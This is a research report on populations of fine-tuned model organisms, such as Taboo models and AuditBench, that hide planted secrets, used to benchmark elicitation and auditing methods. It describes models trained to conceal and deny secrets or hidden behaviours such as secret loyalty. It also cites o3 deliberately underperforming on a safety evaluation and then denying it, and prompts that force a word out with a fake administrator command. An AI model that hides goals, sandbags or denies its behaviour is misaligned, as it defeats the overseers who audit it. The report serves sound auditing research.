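# Populations of AI models with randomly drawn secrets for testing elicitation methods

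## What a population of secret-keeping models is and what it is for

A population of secret-keeping models is a set of AI models that researchers train by one recipe, each with its own secret that it acts on but does not disclose. The secret may be a word, a fact, an instruction, a behaviour, or a trigger (an input pattern that switches a behaviour on). Researchers use these sets to test elicitation methods, which are techniques for uncovering what a model hides, either by getting the model to reveal it or by examining the model's internals. Because the researchers planted each secret, they can mark any guess right or wrong, which they could not do if a model had learned to hide something on its own.

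Models of that second kind are the practical worry. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. A method that can uncover a planted secret might also help in such a case, though how far success with planted secrets carries over is an open question.

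Each model in a population is a model organism. The term comes from biology, where a fruit fly stands in for animals that are harder to study. In AI safety, it means a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known property, to test methods for finding that property. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as simplified proxies for undesired behaviours that arise naturally. It also shows that two models can display a behaviour about equally often, yet an investigator will find it easily in one and hardly at all in the other because they were trained differently. The paper's collection keeps to three behaviours and varies the training method, whereas a population, as this report uses the term from here on, keeps the training method fixed and varies the secret. Each trained model with its own secret is called a variant.

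Researchers make a variant by fine-tuning an existing chat model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. They often train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while leaving the original weights unchanged. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026), for example, used 20 adapters for the same base model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. A population may also include clean controls, which are models that went through the same training without a secret. If an investigator "finds" a secret in a clean control, the method has produced a false alarm.

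The investigator is the person, program or AI agent that tries to find the secret. The referee holds the answers and scores the guesses. A run is one complete attempt by an investigator on one variant, and runs vary widely in size. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the investigator is an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target model until it has produced 25,000 tokens (word fragments) itself, then submits ten predictions. Another language model acts as referee and passes the run if any of the ten captures the true behaviour. Ten guesses is a generous allowance, and any score needs comparing with the chance rate, which is how often the referee would pass a guesser who had never examined the model.

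Investigators also differ in their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only put text into the model and read what comes out. Cywiński and colleagues count as black-box some techniques that an ordinary chat window does not allow, such as prefilling, where the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and the model continues from there. White-box access also lets the investigator read or alter the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass along as it processes text. One white-box tool, the logit lens, turns the activations at a middle layer into a list of the words that the model would be most likely to produce next if processing stopped at that layer.

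### The Taboo model

Much of this research uses a model that plays a version of the board game Taboo. The model gives hints about one word, never says the word, and does not confirm correct guesses. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, May 2025) introduced this model.

The secret word appears nowhere in the training text or the prompt, so an investigator has to elicit it from the model. A model whose word is "gold", for example, is trained on conversations in which the assistant gives hints for gold and the user either asks for another hint or guesses wrongly.

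A weakness of the game is that good hints give the word away. In the May experiments, a second language model that only read the hints guessed correctly more often than the logit lens did. A high score on a Taboo model can therefore reflect skill at word games as much as skill at reading hidden knowledge. In their October paper, Cywiński and colleagues addressed this by using two sets of prompts. One set contains ordinary requests, whose answers contain hints. The other contains direct demands for the secret, which the model usually answers with either the secret or a refusal that carries no information about it. They then measured how much each elicitation method raised the investigator's success over using the prompt and reply alone.

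The May paper had 20 Taboo models, each with a different one-token word (a word that the model handles as a single unit) sampled from a list of 1,000 common English nouns. The October paper, in its revised version of 31 October 2025, names only three words, "gold", "moon" and "flag", and its Taboo results are averages over three models. According to a footnote, the same training setup would work for any word.

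Later researchers mostly used the larger set. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used 20 Taboo models to test language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Balasubramanian and Feizi also list 20 words, and *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) counts 21 models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used the largest collection so far, with 20 words for each of four base models, or 80 variants in total. Comparing a Taboo score from the October 2025 paper with a later one therefore probably means comparing results on three words with results on twenty.

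### Two other families and their guessing tasks

The October paper has two more families of secret-keeping models. In the side-constraint family, the secret is in the prompt. Each prompt pairs an ordinary question with an instruction in Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The instruction might be to reply in Polish, use exactly three sentences, or write only in capitals. The model learns to obey the instruction and never to reveal or decode it for the user.

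A model in the user-gender family is fine-tuned on first-person questions, on topics such as health or lifestyle, with answers that always suit a user of one gender. The model then gives answers suited to, say, a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender when the user asks.

In all three families, the investigator is a language model smaller than the model under study, and it is told beforehand what kind of secret to look for. Without this information, it would have almost no chance of guessing the secret from a single exchange.

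| Family | What the investigator learns beforehand | Guesses | Different secrets in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | The model has a specific secret word | 1, open-ended | 3 words |
| Encoded side constraint | The model follows an encoded instruction | 5, open-ended | 20 instructions |
| User's gender | The model knows the user's gender | 1, from two options | 2 genders |

The side-constraint task allows five guesses because an instruction is much harder to guess than a single word. The referee, GPT-4, rates how close each guess is in meaning to the true instruction and keeps the best rating. Cywiński and colleagues also had to pick a weak investigator, Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot decode Base64, because a stronger one could have decoded the instruction directly from the prompt.

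The number of possible secrets matters a good deal when building a population. Gender has only two values in this setup, so a coin flip is right half the time. The same training would reportedly work for attributes with more possible values, such as age or occupation. The side-constraint family has plenty of possible secrets, but one fine-tuned model handles them all, so averaging over 20 instructions reduces the effect of chance in the instructions but not in the training. Only Taboo has both a trained model for each secret and a large supply of secrets to draw from.

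### What a benchmark should estimate

Suppose that an elicitation method finds the word in the "gold" model in eight runs out of ten. This is a fair estimate of the method's success rate on that model, but hardly anyone needs it because the word is already public. People who build or choose these methods want to know how well a method would work on a secret it hasn't been tried on.

Each possible secret has a true rate at which runs on its model variant succeed, and the goal is to estimate the average of these rates over a stated distribution of secrets. The distribution specifies which secrets are possible and how likely each one is, for example "any one-token word from this list of 1,000 nouns, all equally likely". Researchers cannot train a model for every word on the list, so they draw some words at random and use the average over those to estimate the average over the whole list.

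The average means little unless the rule for drawing secrets is public, because an average over common nouns is poor evidence about rare verbs, let alone ten-word instructions. Given what Szablewski and colleagues found about training methods, the average is specific to the training recipe too. A complete description of what it measures would also name the base model, the training, the investigator's access, and the number of guesses allowed.

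*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for luck in which questions were included. The same applies when elicitation methods are compared on a set of secrets. One method may clearly beat another on "gold", "moon" and "flag" without there being good evidence that it is better at finding secret words in general.

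A score on a fixed set of variants is useful for some comparisons. For example, a researcher who has just fixed a bug in an investigator can rerun it on the same variants to see whether the fix worked. But the score is misleading when reported as a measure of how good the method is in general.

Testing a technique on many models does not guarantee that the results generalise either. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench because earlier work had offered only a handful of targets, too few for general conclusions about auditing techniques. Their benchmark has many more, with 56 models, but these share 14 behaviours, each trained in four ways. The behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, come from a list of concerning behaviours and were not generated by a rule. A technique's average result across the 14 describes those behaviours well, but how far it applies to a fifteenth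 is a matter of judgement. If the behaviours had been drawn at random, this could be calculated.

### Three faults of a single target

The most obvious problem with a benchmark that has only one secret is that the secret may be unusually easy or hard to elicit. Scores vary even among short, familiar nouns, and the ranking of methods can vary too. Balasubramanian and Feizi's search agent did worse on average than an activation oracle across the 20 Taboo words, but it matched or beat the oracle on "blue", "book", "moon" and "rock", so a researcher testing only the "moon" model would have seen no reason to prefer the oracle.

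More runs on the same word cannot show how much a method's success varies between words. Suppose a method always succeeds on half of all words and always fails on the other half, for a true average of 50%. A researcher with one model, trained on one word, who runs the method a hundred times will get either a hundred successes or none. Either result looks conclusive but is off by 50 percentage points, because the extra runs only reduce uncertainty about that one word. Real evaluations can have a milder version of this problem. The October Taboo evaluation set has 1,000 prompt-and-reply pairs, from 100 prompts with ten replies each, but the sample for estimating how a method does on a new word is only three words.

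The remaining fault is that investigators who know the target tune their methods to it, even when they are honest. In May 2025 Cywiński and colleagues traced the probability of the word "smile" through the layers of the "smile" model and saw it peak around layers 30 to 37. They chose to read layer 32, where they said the secret word had frequently surfaced. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but it favored a layer that worked well for words they already knew, so their scores on those words probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. Nobody can say by how much without testing fresh words. Keeping back some of the prompts, as they did in October, helps less than it might seem to, because the answer to a new question to the "gold" model is still "gold".

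Publication makes this worse, because the names of the public Taboo adapters for Gemma 2 9B end in the secret word. The web page title of a newer adapter for Gemma 3, *gemma 3 12b it taboo flame*, also includes the word. Someone who has seen the 20 published words can guess the right one one time in twenty without prompting the model, compared with roughly one time in a thousand for someone who knows only that the word came from a list of 1,000 nouns.

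## How much results differ from one secret to the next

Testing a method on only one secret can mislead, because methods find some secrets more often than others. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one secret's success rate and the average over all secrets. The between-secret variance is its square. Papers on elicitation rarely report either figure, but several publish enough numbers to calculate one or to set a lower limit on it. The standard deviations mostly fall between 10 and 40 percentage points, and the choice of secret sometimes changes which method performs best.

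### Fourteen behaviours in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. They used two ways to instil the behaviour and two ways to discourage the model from confessing it, and trained one model for each combination. All 56 models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. The investigator agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 tool settings, for a total of 11,648 runs. Each behaviour has 64 runs per tool setting, split evenly among the four kinds of training.

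In the default setting, the agent can only chat with the model and set its system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). Sheshadri and colleagues report in a March 2026 blog post that the agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which show up in nearly every reply. It often failed to find data poisoning, secret loyalty and "contextual optimism", where the model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

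Another setting adds results from Petri, an open-source auditing agent. Petri puts the model through 106 preset scenarios, in conversations of up to 15 turns, and the investigator receives summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. Across all the behaviours, the investigator did about equally well with and without the summaries, but it found a different set of behaviours in each setting. With the summaries, it picked up deference to users, which single questions tend to miss, but overlooked some behaviours that the default agent normally finds. A researcher who tested only one behaviour could therefore have concluded either that the summaries help or that they do harm, depending on the behaviour.

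The gains probably come from Petri's long conversations, which leave time for behaviours that emerge over several turns, such as deference. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the losses to agents relying too heavily on the summaries and exploring less on their own.

The paper charts the success rate for every model but doesn't tabulate the rates, so the standard deviation over the 14 behaviours can only be roughly estimated. In the March post, Sheshadri and colleagues put the default agent's average at about 37%, measured before they retrained some of the models. If the agent found the three easy behaviours in nine runs out of ten, it must have averaged about 23% on the other eleven, and the standard deviation would be at least 28 points.

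The tools differ widely on behaviours that appear only in certain contexts. One model is quietly sceptical of AI regulation, and the default agent never found this in 16 runs. Different tools raised the count by very different amounts:

- Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret, raised it to 3 of 16.
- Steering the model's activations toward those of a confession raised it to 5.
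- Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, raised it to 14.
- Scaffolded user sampling, in which a helper model sets up many conversations and the target writes the user's next message, raised it to 16.

On contextual optimism, none of the tools that look inside the model helped. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 16 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. So activation oracles look nearly as good as the best tool on one behaviour and useless on the other. The comparison may slightly overstate how well activation oracles work, since the team used the regulation model, but not the contextual-optimism models, while tuning its tools.

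Good evidence leads to a correct guess more often for some behaviours than for others. For a model that writes code to pass particular test cases, the sparse autoencoder produced features about the input format of competitive programming problems, which is close to the secret, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding and did not find it. For the regulation model, features about AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it guessed correctly in three runs.

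### Twenty common nouns

AuditBench's behaviours differ in kind, so some are much easier to find than others. The first Taboo study suggests that results are also uneven across Taboo models, even though their secrets are all short, familiar nouns. In May 2025 Cywiński and colleagues made ten attempts on each of their 20 randomly drawn words. For each method, they published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of words found at least once. Together, these two shares give a lot of information about how much results vary between words.

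With one guess per attempt, the logit lens succeeded in 33 of 200 attempts (16.5%). If every word had been equally hard, the chance of finding a given word at least once in ten attempts would have been 1 − (1 − 0.165)¹⁰, or about 83%, and the method would have found about 17 of the 20 words. It found only seven, an average of nearly five times each. Differences between prompts cannot explain this, because if some prompts had worked better than others for every word alike, the expected number of words found would have been higher than 17.

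The same arithmetic works for the study's other methods. The last column below gives the lowest standard deviation that fits the published numbers, assuming that each method succeeded equally often on every word it found at least once.

| Method | Successful attempts | Words found at least once | Words expected if all were equally hard | Lowest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, one guess | 16.5% | 7 of 20 | 17 | 23 points |
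| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 12% | 7 of 20 | 14 | 17 points |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 35% | 15 of 20 | 20 | 21 points |
| Prefilled answer after three turns of play | 57.5% | 14 of 20 | 20 | 39 points |
| Second model reading the hints | 54.5% | 19 of 20 | 20 | 13 points |

With only ten attempts per word, luck accounts for some of this spread. Correcting for it would reduce the logit lens's spread from 23 points to about 21.

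In the last two rows, prefilling and hint-reading succeeded about equally often on average, but prefilling worked in about eight attempts out of ten on 14 words and never on the other six. A researcher who had tested only one of these words, picked at random, would have had a 30% chance of concluding that prefilling doesn't work, compared with 5% for hint-reading. How much the word matters therefore also depends on the method, and a method whose results vary widely between words needs to be tested on more of them before its average means much.

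### Why a Taboo score can move

In the best-known result on the 20 Taboo models, an activation oracle built by Karvonen and colleagues identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They used prompts that demand the secret directly, and the models gave harmless replies. They then fed the activations from the whole exchange to the oracle and asked it a single question. They took the 4% figure from the October 2025 work of Cywiński and colleagues, who used a longer, hand-tuned procedure.

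Both figures depend on the choice of secret words. Replacing one word in a set of twenty can change the average by up to five percentage points, and replacing one in a set of three can change it by up to 33. If the 4% is an average over the three words that the October paper names and the 21% is an average over twenty, part of the gap could come from the difference between the two sets of words.

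The oracle's score also depends on choices unrelated to the secret words. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question to the oracle and reported the one that had done better on a separate set of validation prompts. They also found that giving the oracle the activations from a single token could work better on Taboo than giving it the whole exchange, which they had used for simplicity and consistency. The oracle is probably the better method, especially as it also beat the earlier interpretability methods on the side-constraint and user-gender models, but it is much less certain that it is five times as good.

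### Five words and the same oracle

The most detailed results for individual words come from *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026). Bersia and Gaintseva trained Taboo models on five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. They made four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for each word, for a total of 20 models. Two of the four are "cooperative" and give hints freely, while the other two are "strict" and resist attempts to extract the word. Within each pair, they trained one model only on Taboo data and the other on an even mix of Taboo data and ordinary chat.

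They collected activations under five conditions, with 100 prompts each and three samples per prompt:

- a request for a hint
- an attempt to force the word out of the model, for example with a fake administrator command
- a request for a hint, followed by a neutral reply that the researchers supplied, such as "Okay, got it."
- an instruction to think about the word without revealing it
- an unrelated question, such as a sum

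The neutral-reply condition gives the cleanest comparison between words because the text is the same for every model, so any clue to the word has to come from the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva asked the oracle for the secret word and scored its answer in four ways: whether it named the exact word, whether it named the word or something close in meaning, what probability it gave the word, and how many other tokens it ranked above the word. The first four columns of figures below show these scores for an oracle trained on the original Qwen model and tested on the cooperative models with pure Taboo training. The last column gives the word's rank in a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens under a different method, a version of the logit lens that they applied to the average difference between the Taboo model's activations and the original model's.

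| Secret word | Exact answers | Exact or close answers | Mean probability of the word | Tokens ranked above it (median) | Place in the logit lens list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 96% | 96% | 0.59 | 0 | about 97,700 |
| Moon | 76% | 76% | 0.28 | 0 | 2,486 |
| Wave | 56% | 56% | 0.15 | 1 | 1,815 |
| Flag | 52% | 52% | 0.29 | 0 | about 35,500 |
| Leaf | 40% | 40% | 0.09 | 2 | 138 |

The percentages in this table are based on 25 judged answers per word, so a single answer accounts for four points. A broader count, which checks only whether the oracle's answer contains the secret word, gives 98% for book, 85% for moon, 63% for flag, 60% for wave and 34% for leaf, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The choice of measure also matters, since the oracle gave flag about twice the probability it gave wave but named it no more often.

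With the logit lens, the order is nearly reversed. It did best on "leaf", the oracle's worst word, and no better than chance on "book", the oracle's best. A benchmark built on "book" alone would make the oracle look nearly perfect and this version of the logit lens worthless, although both methods were applied to the same models and text. A word's difficulty may depend entirely on the method.

The spread also depends on how hard the task is overall, so a benchmark that is too easy or too hard can hide large differences between secrets. When the same cooperative models gave hints, the oracle's success rates ranged only from 90% for leaf to 96% for flag, a standard deviation of about 2 points, because all the rates were close to the maximum. With hints from the strict models, the rates ranged from 28% for leaf to 56% for flag, a standard deviation of 12 points. When the strict models faced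 attempts to force the word out, the oracle failed completely or almost completely on all five words.

### Oracles with blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva mainly wanted to know whether an oracle gets better at reading a word if it trains on activations from a model that hides that word. They expected this training to help, but it often made the oracle worse at reading that word. The table shows how often three kinds of oracle named the word when the cooperative models with pure Taboo training gave hints.

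| Secret word | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracles trained on models hiding other words | Oracle trained on the model hiding this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 96% | 83% | 47% |
| Wave | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Book | 94% | 78% | 45% |
| Moon | 94% | 82% | 46% |
| Leaf | 90% | 49% | 14% |
| Average | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Standard deviation | 2 points | 15 points | 16 points |

Any training on a Taboo model made the oracles worse, but training on the model with the same word did far more damage. A simple classifier using the oracle's own activations could still tell which of the five words was involved more than 90% of the time, so the information was present and the failure arose in turning it into an answer. When the researchers removed the oracle's training from a band of its middle layers, the probability of the correct word rose by a factor of about 1.5 for moon and about 3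 for wave.

The effect was much weaker with strict models. On hints from strict models with pure Taboo training, the oracles averaged 37% on their own word and 39% on other words, and the wave oracle did slightly better on its own word than the others did. The blind spot is therefore real but depends on both the word and the training. Where it appeared, exposure to a secret lowered the oracle's score on it, whereas the usual worry about known targets is that exposure raises an investigator's score. A test on that one word would therefore make the oracle look far worse than it is in general.

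A further experiment used one model that hides both leaf and moon. When it gave hints, the oracle trained on the original model gave moon a probability of 0.32 and leaf only 0.06. Both numbers come from the same trained model, prompts and activations, so this is about as close as any of these studies comes to varying only the secret. But the two words compete for a single answer. In models with only one secret, the same oracle gave leaf and moon almost equal probabilities on hint prompts, 0.63 and 0.60.

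The difference between the two words also led Bersia and Gaintseva to misinterpret their results. They write that the moon oracle gave moon a lower probability than leaf, but their table shows 0.14 for moon and 0.07 for leaf. The blind spot is visible only in comparison with the oracle trained on the original model, which gave moon a probability of 0.32. Leaf's probability was almost the same with both oracles.

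### Secret, training or prompt?

When an elicitation method succeeds on one variant and fails on another, the secret is only one possible cause. The researchers may have trained the two variants differently or used different prompts on them. Even when the training method and prompts are the same, training involves chance. For example, the random seed changes the order of the training examples, and another language model usually writes new examples for each secret.

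Training method has a large effect on results, and two of the studies can separate it from the effect of the secret because they trained every secret in several ways. In AuditBench, models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found the same difference using a technique that compares a fine-tuned model with a reference model. One version of the technique greatly improved results on AuditBench's document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on the conversation-trained ones.

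In Bersia and Gaintseva's study, going from cooperative to strict training cut the average success rate on hint prompts from 94% to 44%, a bigger drop than most of the gaps between words. Ordinary chat in the training data also seems to matter. When prompts tried to force the word out of the cooperative models, the oracle named it 74% of the time after pure Taboo training and 40% after training on an even mix of Taboo and chat data. The Taboo models that Karvonen and colleagues tested had 90% chat in their training data, which may partly explain the lower figure of 21%, though the base model was also different. A benchmark builder can hold these factors constant by using the same recipe for every model, but results still differ between secrets.

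Both Taboo studies that allow a comparison between words used the same prompts for every word, so prompts alone cannot explain the differences between words. Prompts do strongly affect the success rate, however. On one cooperative leaf model, the oracle's rate was 90% with hints, 34% with neutral replies and 0% with unrelated questions. AuditBench's agent writes its own prompts in each run, so luck with prompts causes variation between runs on the same model, and averaging over 16 runs removes much of it.

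None of these studies can fully separate the effect of the secret from random variation in training, because none trained the same secret by the same method with more than one seed.

| Study | Secrets | Separates secret from training method? | Separates secret from prompts? | Separates secret from training luck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, AuditBench | 14 behaviours | Yes, four kinds of training for each | Largely, through repeated runs | No |
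| Cywiński and colleagues, May 2025 | 20 words | One method throughout | Yes, same prompts | No |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Taboo test | 20 words | One method throughout | Same prompts, but only an overall score | No |
| Bersia and Gaintseva | 5 words | Yes, four kinds of training for each | Yes, same prompts | Only in part |

The evidence is mixed on whether training luck is the main cause of these differences. Bersia and Gaintseva's two sets of strict models, with and without ordinary chat in their training, produced almost the same results on hint prompts: 56% and 56% for flag, 55% and 54% for book, 46% and 42% for moon, 35% and 33% for wave, and 28% and 26% for leaf. If training luck were the main cause, the two sets should agree less closely. But all these models share one random seed and probably much of their training data, and the same oracle read them all, so the oracle's quirks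 may explain part of the pattern.

Models trained with the same recipe can also behave differently. Among the strict models with pure Taboo training, the book model refused 15.5% of requests for a hint and the leaf model refused 28.4%. In AuditBench, a bug in the data for one training method taught some models to continue past their reply and write the user's next message. The bug affected some behaviours more than others, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain the affected models and repeat their experiments.

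The same confusion can make a method look better than it is. Bersia and Gaintseva trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations which word it was hiding. The classifiers were right more than 98% of the time, even when the model was doing sums. They point out that the training and test data included examples from the same trained models, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise individual models by some quirk of their training. However, classifiers trained on one version of the models also worked well on other versions, which suggests that at least part of the signal comes from the word itself.

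The spread between variants includes the effects of both the secret and the training run. Estimating how well a method will do on a new variant doesn't require separating these effects, because a new variant comes with a new secret and a new training run. But to show that "leaf" is a hard word, one would have to train several leaf models with different seeds and freshly written data, then do the same for other words.

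## Drawing the secrets

Because results vary so much from one secret to the next, a benchmark's score depends heavily on which secrets its builders choose and how they choose them. A random draw has five steps:

1. Define the pool, which is the full list of secrets that a variant could have.
2. Fix the distribution over that pool.
3. Draw the secrets with a random number generator and record its seed, the starting number that makes the draw repeatable.
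4. Assign the secrets to variants.
5. Add clean controls.

The pool should be settled before the draw, because a builder who sees the draw first can drop an awkward word and unintentionally change what the score measures. A recorded seed lets other people repeat the draw later and confirm that nobody swapped a word. But anyone with both the seed and the pool can work out every answer, so the referee should keep the seed private until scoring ends.

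If the variants differ in base model or training method, the secrets should also be assigned to them at random, or one training method may end up with most of the easy words.

A model that never learned to play Taboo makes a poor clean control, because it gives no hints and is therefore easy to identify. A better control might play the game with a different word in every conversation, so that it behaves like the other variants but has no fixed secret. Controls also help test the automated judge. When Szablewski and colleagues checked models with no planted behaviour, their judge still reported the behaviour in 0.02% of replies to unrelated prompts.

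### What belongs in a pool

A referee should be able to check each answer exactly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses the Taboo task because a guess either matches the secret word or doesn't, so no person or model has to grade it. Looser marking can change the result. For example, the blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found in their oracles lowered scores by 59 percentage points under exact marking, but by 48 when a language model also accepted close associates of the word.

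Even single-word secrets need a rule for which answers count as correct. Cywiński and colleagues found in October 2025 that Taboo training strongly suppresses the English form of the secret word, and that prefilling works noticeably better when the prompt asks for the word in another language. The referee therefore has to decide in advance whether to accept a translation, such as "oro" for "gold".

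Secrets should not overlap in meaning. EvilScript's Hugging Face model card, *Taboo Target Model*, lists the widely used Taboo words, which include blue and green, song and dance, and snow and cloud. These pairs cause no problem when a guess must match the secret exactly, but a lenient grader might accept one word for the other.

Instructions overlap more easily than words do. Cywiński and colleagues tested whether their side-constraint model followed encoded instructions with 20 that were not used in training, but these cover only about ten distinct ideas. Six are requests for energy or enthusiasm, including "show maximum excitement", "demonstrate wild enthusiasm" and "express boundless energy". Two are for brevity, two for wordiness, two for anger and two for exaggeration.

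The same method of preparing data and training should work for every secret in the pool. Szablewski and colleagues planted three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For their most realistic training method, they prepared the data differently for each quirk. They found that data preparation affects how easily a tool can find a quirk, so if the cake quirk is easier or harder to find than the submarine quirk in those models, the data may be the reason. With another method, training on documents about the quirk, the submarine quirk showed up in the OLMo models' ordinary replies, so the researchers dropped those models from the main results.

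A secret should also be absent from the base model. One limitation of AuditBench, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, is that its base model, Llama 3.3 70B, has quirks of its own, so an investigator may report a real problem that nobody planted. The referee would then have to mark a true finding as wrong.

### What a guesser scores without the model

The last requirement is a low chance rate. If all secrets are equally likely, the chance rate is the number of guesses divided by the number of secrets. Ten guesses at a word from a list of 1,000 succeed 1% of the time, while one guess between two options for a user's gender succeeds 50% of the time.

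With unequal probabilities, the best blind strategy is to name the most likely secrets, and the chance rate is the sum of their probabilities. This rate can be far higher than under an even draw. Suppose a builder draws from the same 1,000 words in proportion to how often people use them, and that word use follows Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A guesser who knows about the skew can then name the ten most common words and be right 39% of the time, compared with 1% for ten guesses under an even draw.

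Short lists have the same weakness. If AuditBench's variants are spread evenly across its 14 behaviours, someone who has read the list can guess any ten and include the right one 71% of the time. For the 20 encoded instructions, five guesses (enthusiasm, brevity, wordiness, anger and exaggeration) would be roughly right for 14, or 70%.

The builder can calculate the chance rate only when marking is exact and it is clear what the guesser knows. Otherwise the builder has to measure it. Any benchmark should include a baseline investigator that never sees the model but gets the same instructions, number of guesses and referee as the other investigators.

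The October study included a similar measurement, in which the auditor saw only a direct demand for the secret and the model's reply. The auditor scored 1.1% on Taboo, 50.5% on gender and 13.4% on side constraints. The 13.4% reflects partial credit for vague guesses, so no formula would have predicted it.

A known chance rate makes scores easier to compare. If a method identifies a fraction *s* of secrets and guesses the rest with chance rate *c*, its expected score is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*. On ordinary requests to the gender models, descriptions from a sparse autoencoder raised the auditor's score to 85%. With a chance rate of 50%, that corresponds to identifying about 71% of the secrets without guessing. The logit lens's score of 68% corresponds to 36%.

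Knowing the pool can also help an investigator that does have access to the model. Torrielli and colleagues tested four activation oracles on 20 Taboo words, first letting each oracle answer freely and then having it score each of the 20 candidates. Scoring the candidates raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for one. A random guess among 20 words is right only 5% of the time, so chance can't explain most of the gain. Torrielli and colleagues think that in free answers, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right word. Two papers that test the same oracle on the same models can therefore report very different scores if only one gives the oracle the list of candidates.

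A benchmark's builders should state whether investigators know the pool of possible secrets. If the pool has 1,000 words, they can publish it, because knowing the list barely helps someone who is guessing blindly.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 720 models, uses another version of this baseline. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule about ten listed attributes. The rule is a decision tree, a short series of tests such as "is the price above a certain level?" The investigator sees ten of the model's decisions and has to predict others. Zhong and colleagues balanced the rules so that each gives the rarer answer at least 40% of the time, so a guesser can't score 95% by always saying no.

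They also wrote a simple program that finds decision trees that fit the ten examples and combines their votes. It is given the fact that the hidden rules are decision trees, but it uses neither a language model nor the target's internals. On target models not trained to explain themselves, it averaged 77.1%. A language model given the same ten examples averaged 75.0%, and adding the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder left it at about that level. Only the gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each attribute, beat the program, with 77.9% and 79.7%. Without this baseline, 77% might have looked like evidence that an investigator had read something inside the model.

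### How the pool limits the conclusions

Training more models doesn't enlarge the pool of secrets. A researcher could train a hundred models whose secret is the user's gender and still have only two secrets, "male" and "female". The method's average score would be very precise for those two secrets under that training recipe, but it would give almost no evidence about whether the method could find a user's age or job.

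A builder could fix this by drawing secrets from a wider pool. The same training should also work for occupations, so the builder could list several hundred of them and draw from that list. The score would then be an estimate for occupations, and the chance rate would fall from 50% to well under 1%.

A pool can also be smaller than it looks, so that random draws repeat. Pando's simplest rules test a single attribute. With ten attributes, a cutoff near the middle and two possible directions, there are only about 20 such rules. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models with these rules for each setting and drew a rule at random for each model, which gives about 13 different rules on average. Rules that test four attributes rarely repeat, because there are 210 ways to choose the attributes alone.

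### Random draws and hand-picked lists

Drawing secrets at random lets researchers make statistical claims about secrets they haven't tested. If a method works on 12 of 20 words drawn with equal probability from a list of 1,000, a researcher can calculate a range for its success rate on the other 980. That calculation isn't justified if the 20 words were hand-picked, so the researcher has to argue that they are typical.

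Most collections of concerning behaviours are hand-picked, and one good reason for this is realism. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models with three biases in medical reasoning. They lean towards rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, aggressive treatment when the patient is young, and low doses when the patient is Asian. A medical model could plausibly learn such shortcuts from its training data, whereas a deployed model is unlikely to hide the word "flame".

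Another reason is to cover rare but important cases. If a pool has 1,000 behaviours and five of them would be catastrophic, a random draw of 20 has only about a 10% chance of including any of the five. A benchmark that never tests for sabotage would be hard to defend, even if its secrets were drawn fairly.

Zhong and colleagues accept the loss of realism, arguing that negative results from artificial rules are still informative because a tool that fails on a simple planted rule is unlikely to succeed on a real audit. This seems right, but success on artificial rules is much weaker evidence that a tool will work on a real audit, since it may work on decision trees only because they are simple.

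A builder can combine the two approaches by drawing most of the population at random, adding a few hand-picked behaviours that matter most, and reporting the two scores separately. Unlike the random score, an average of the two would not describe any defined pool.

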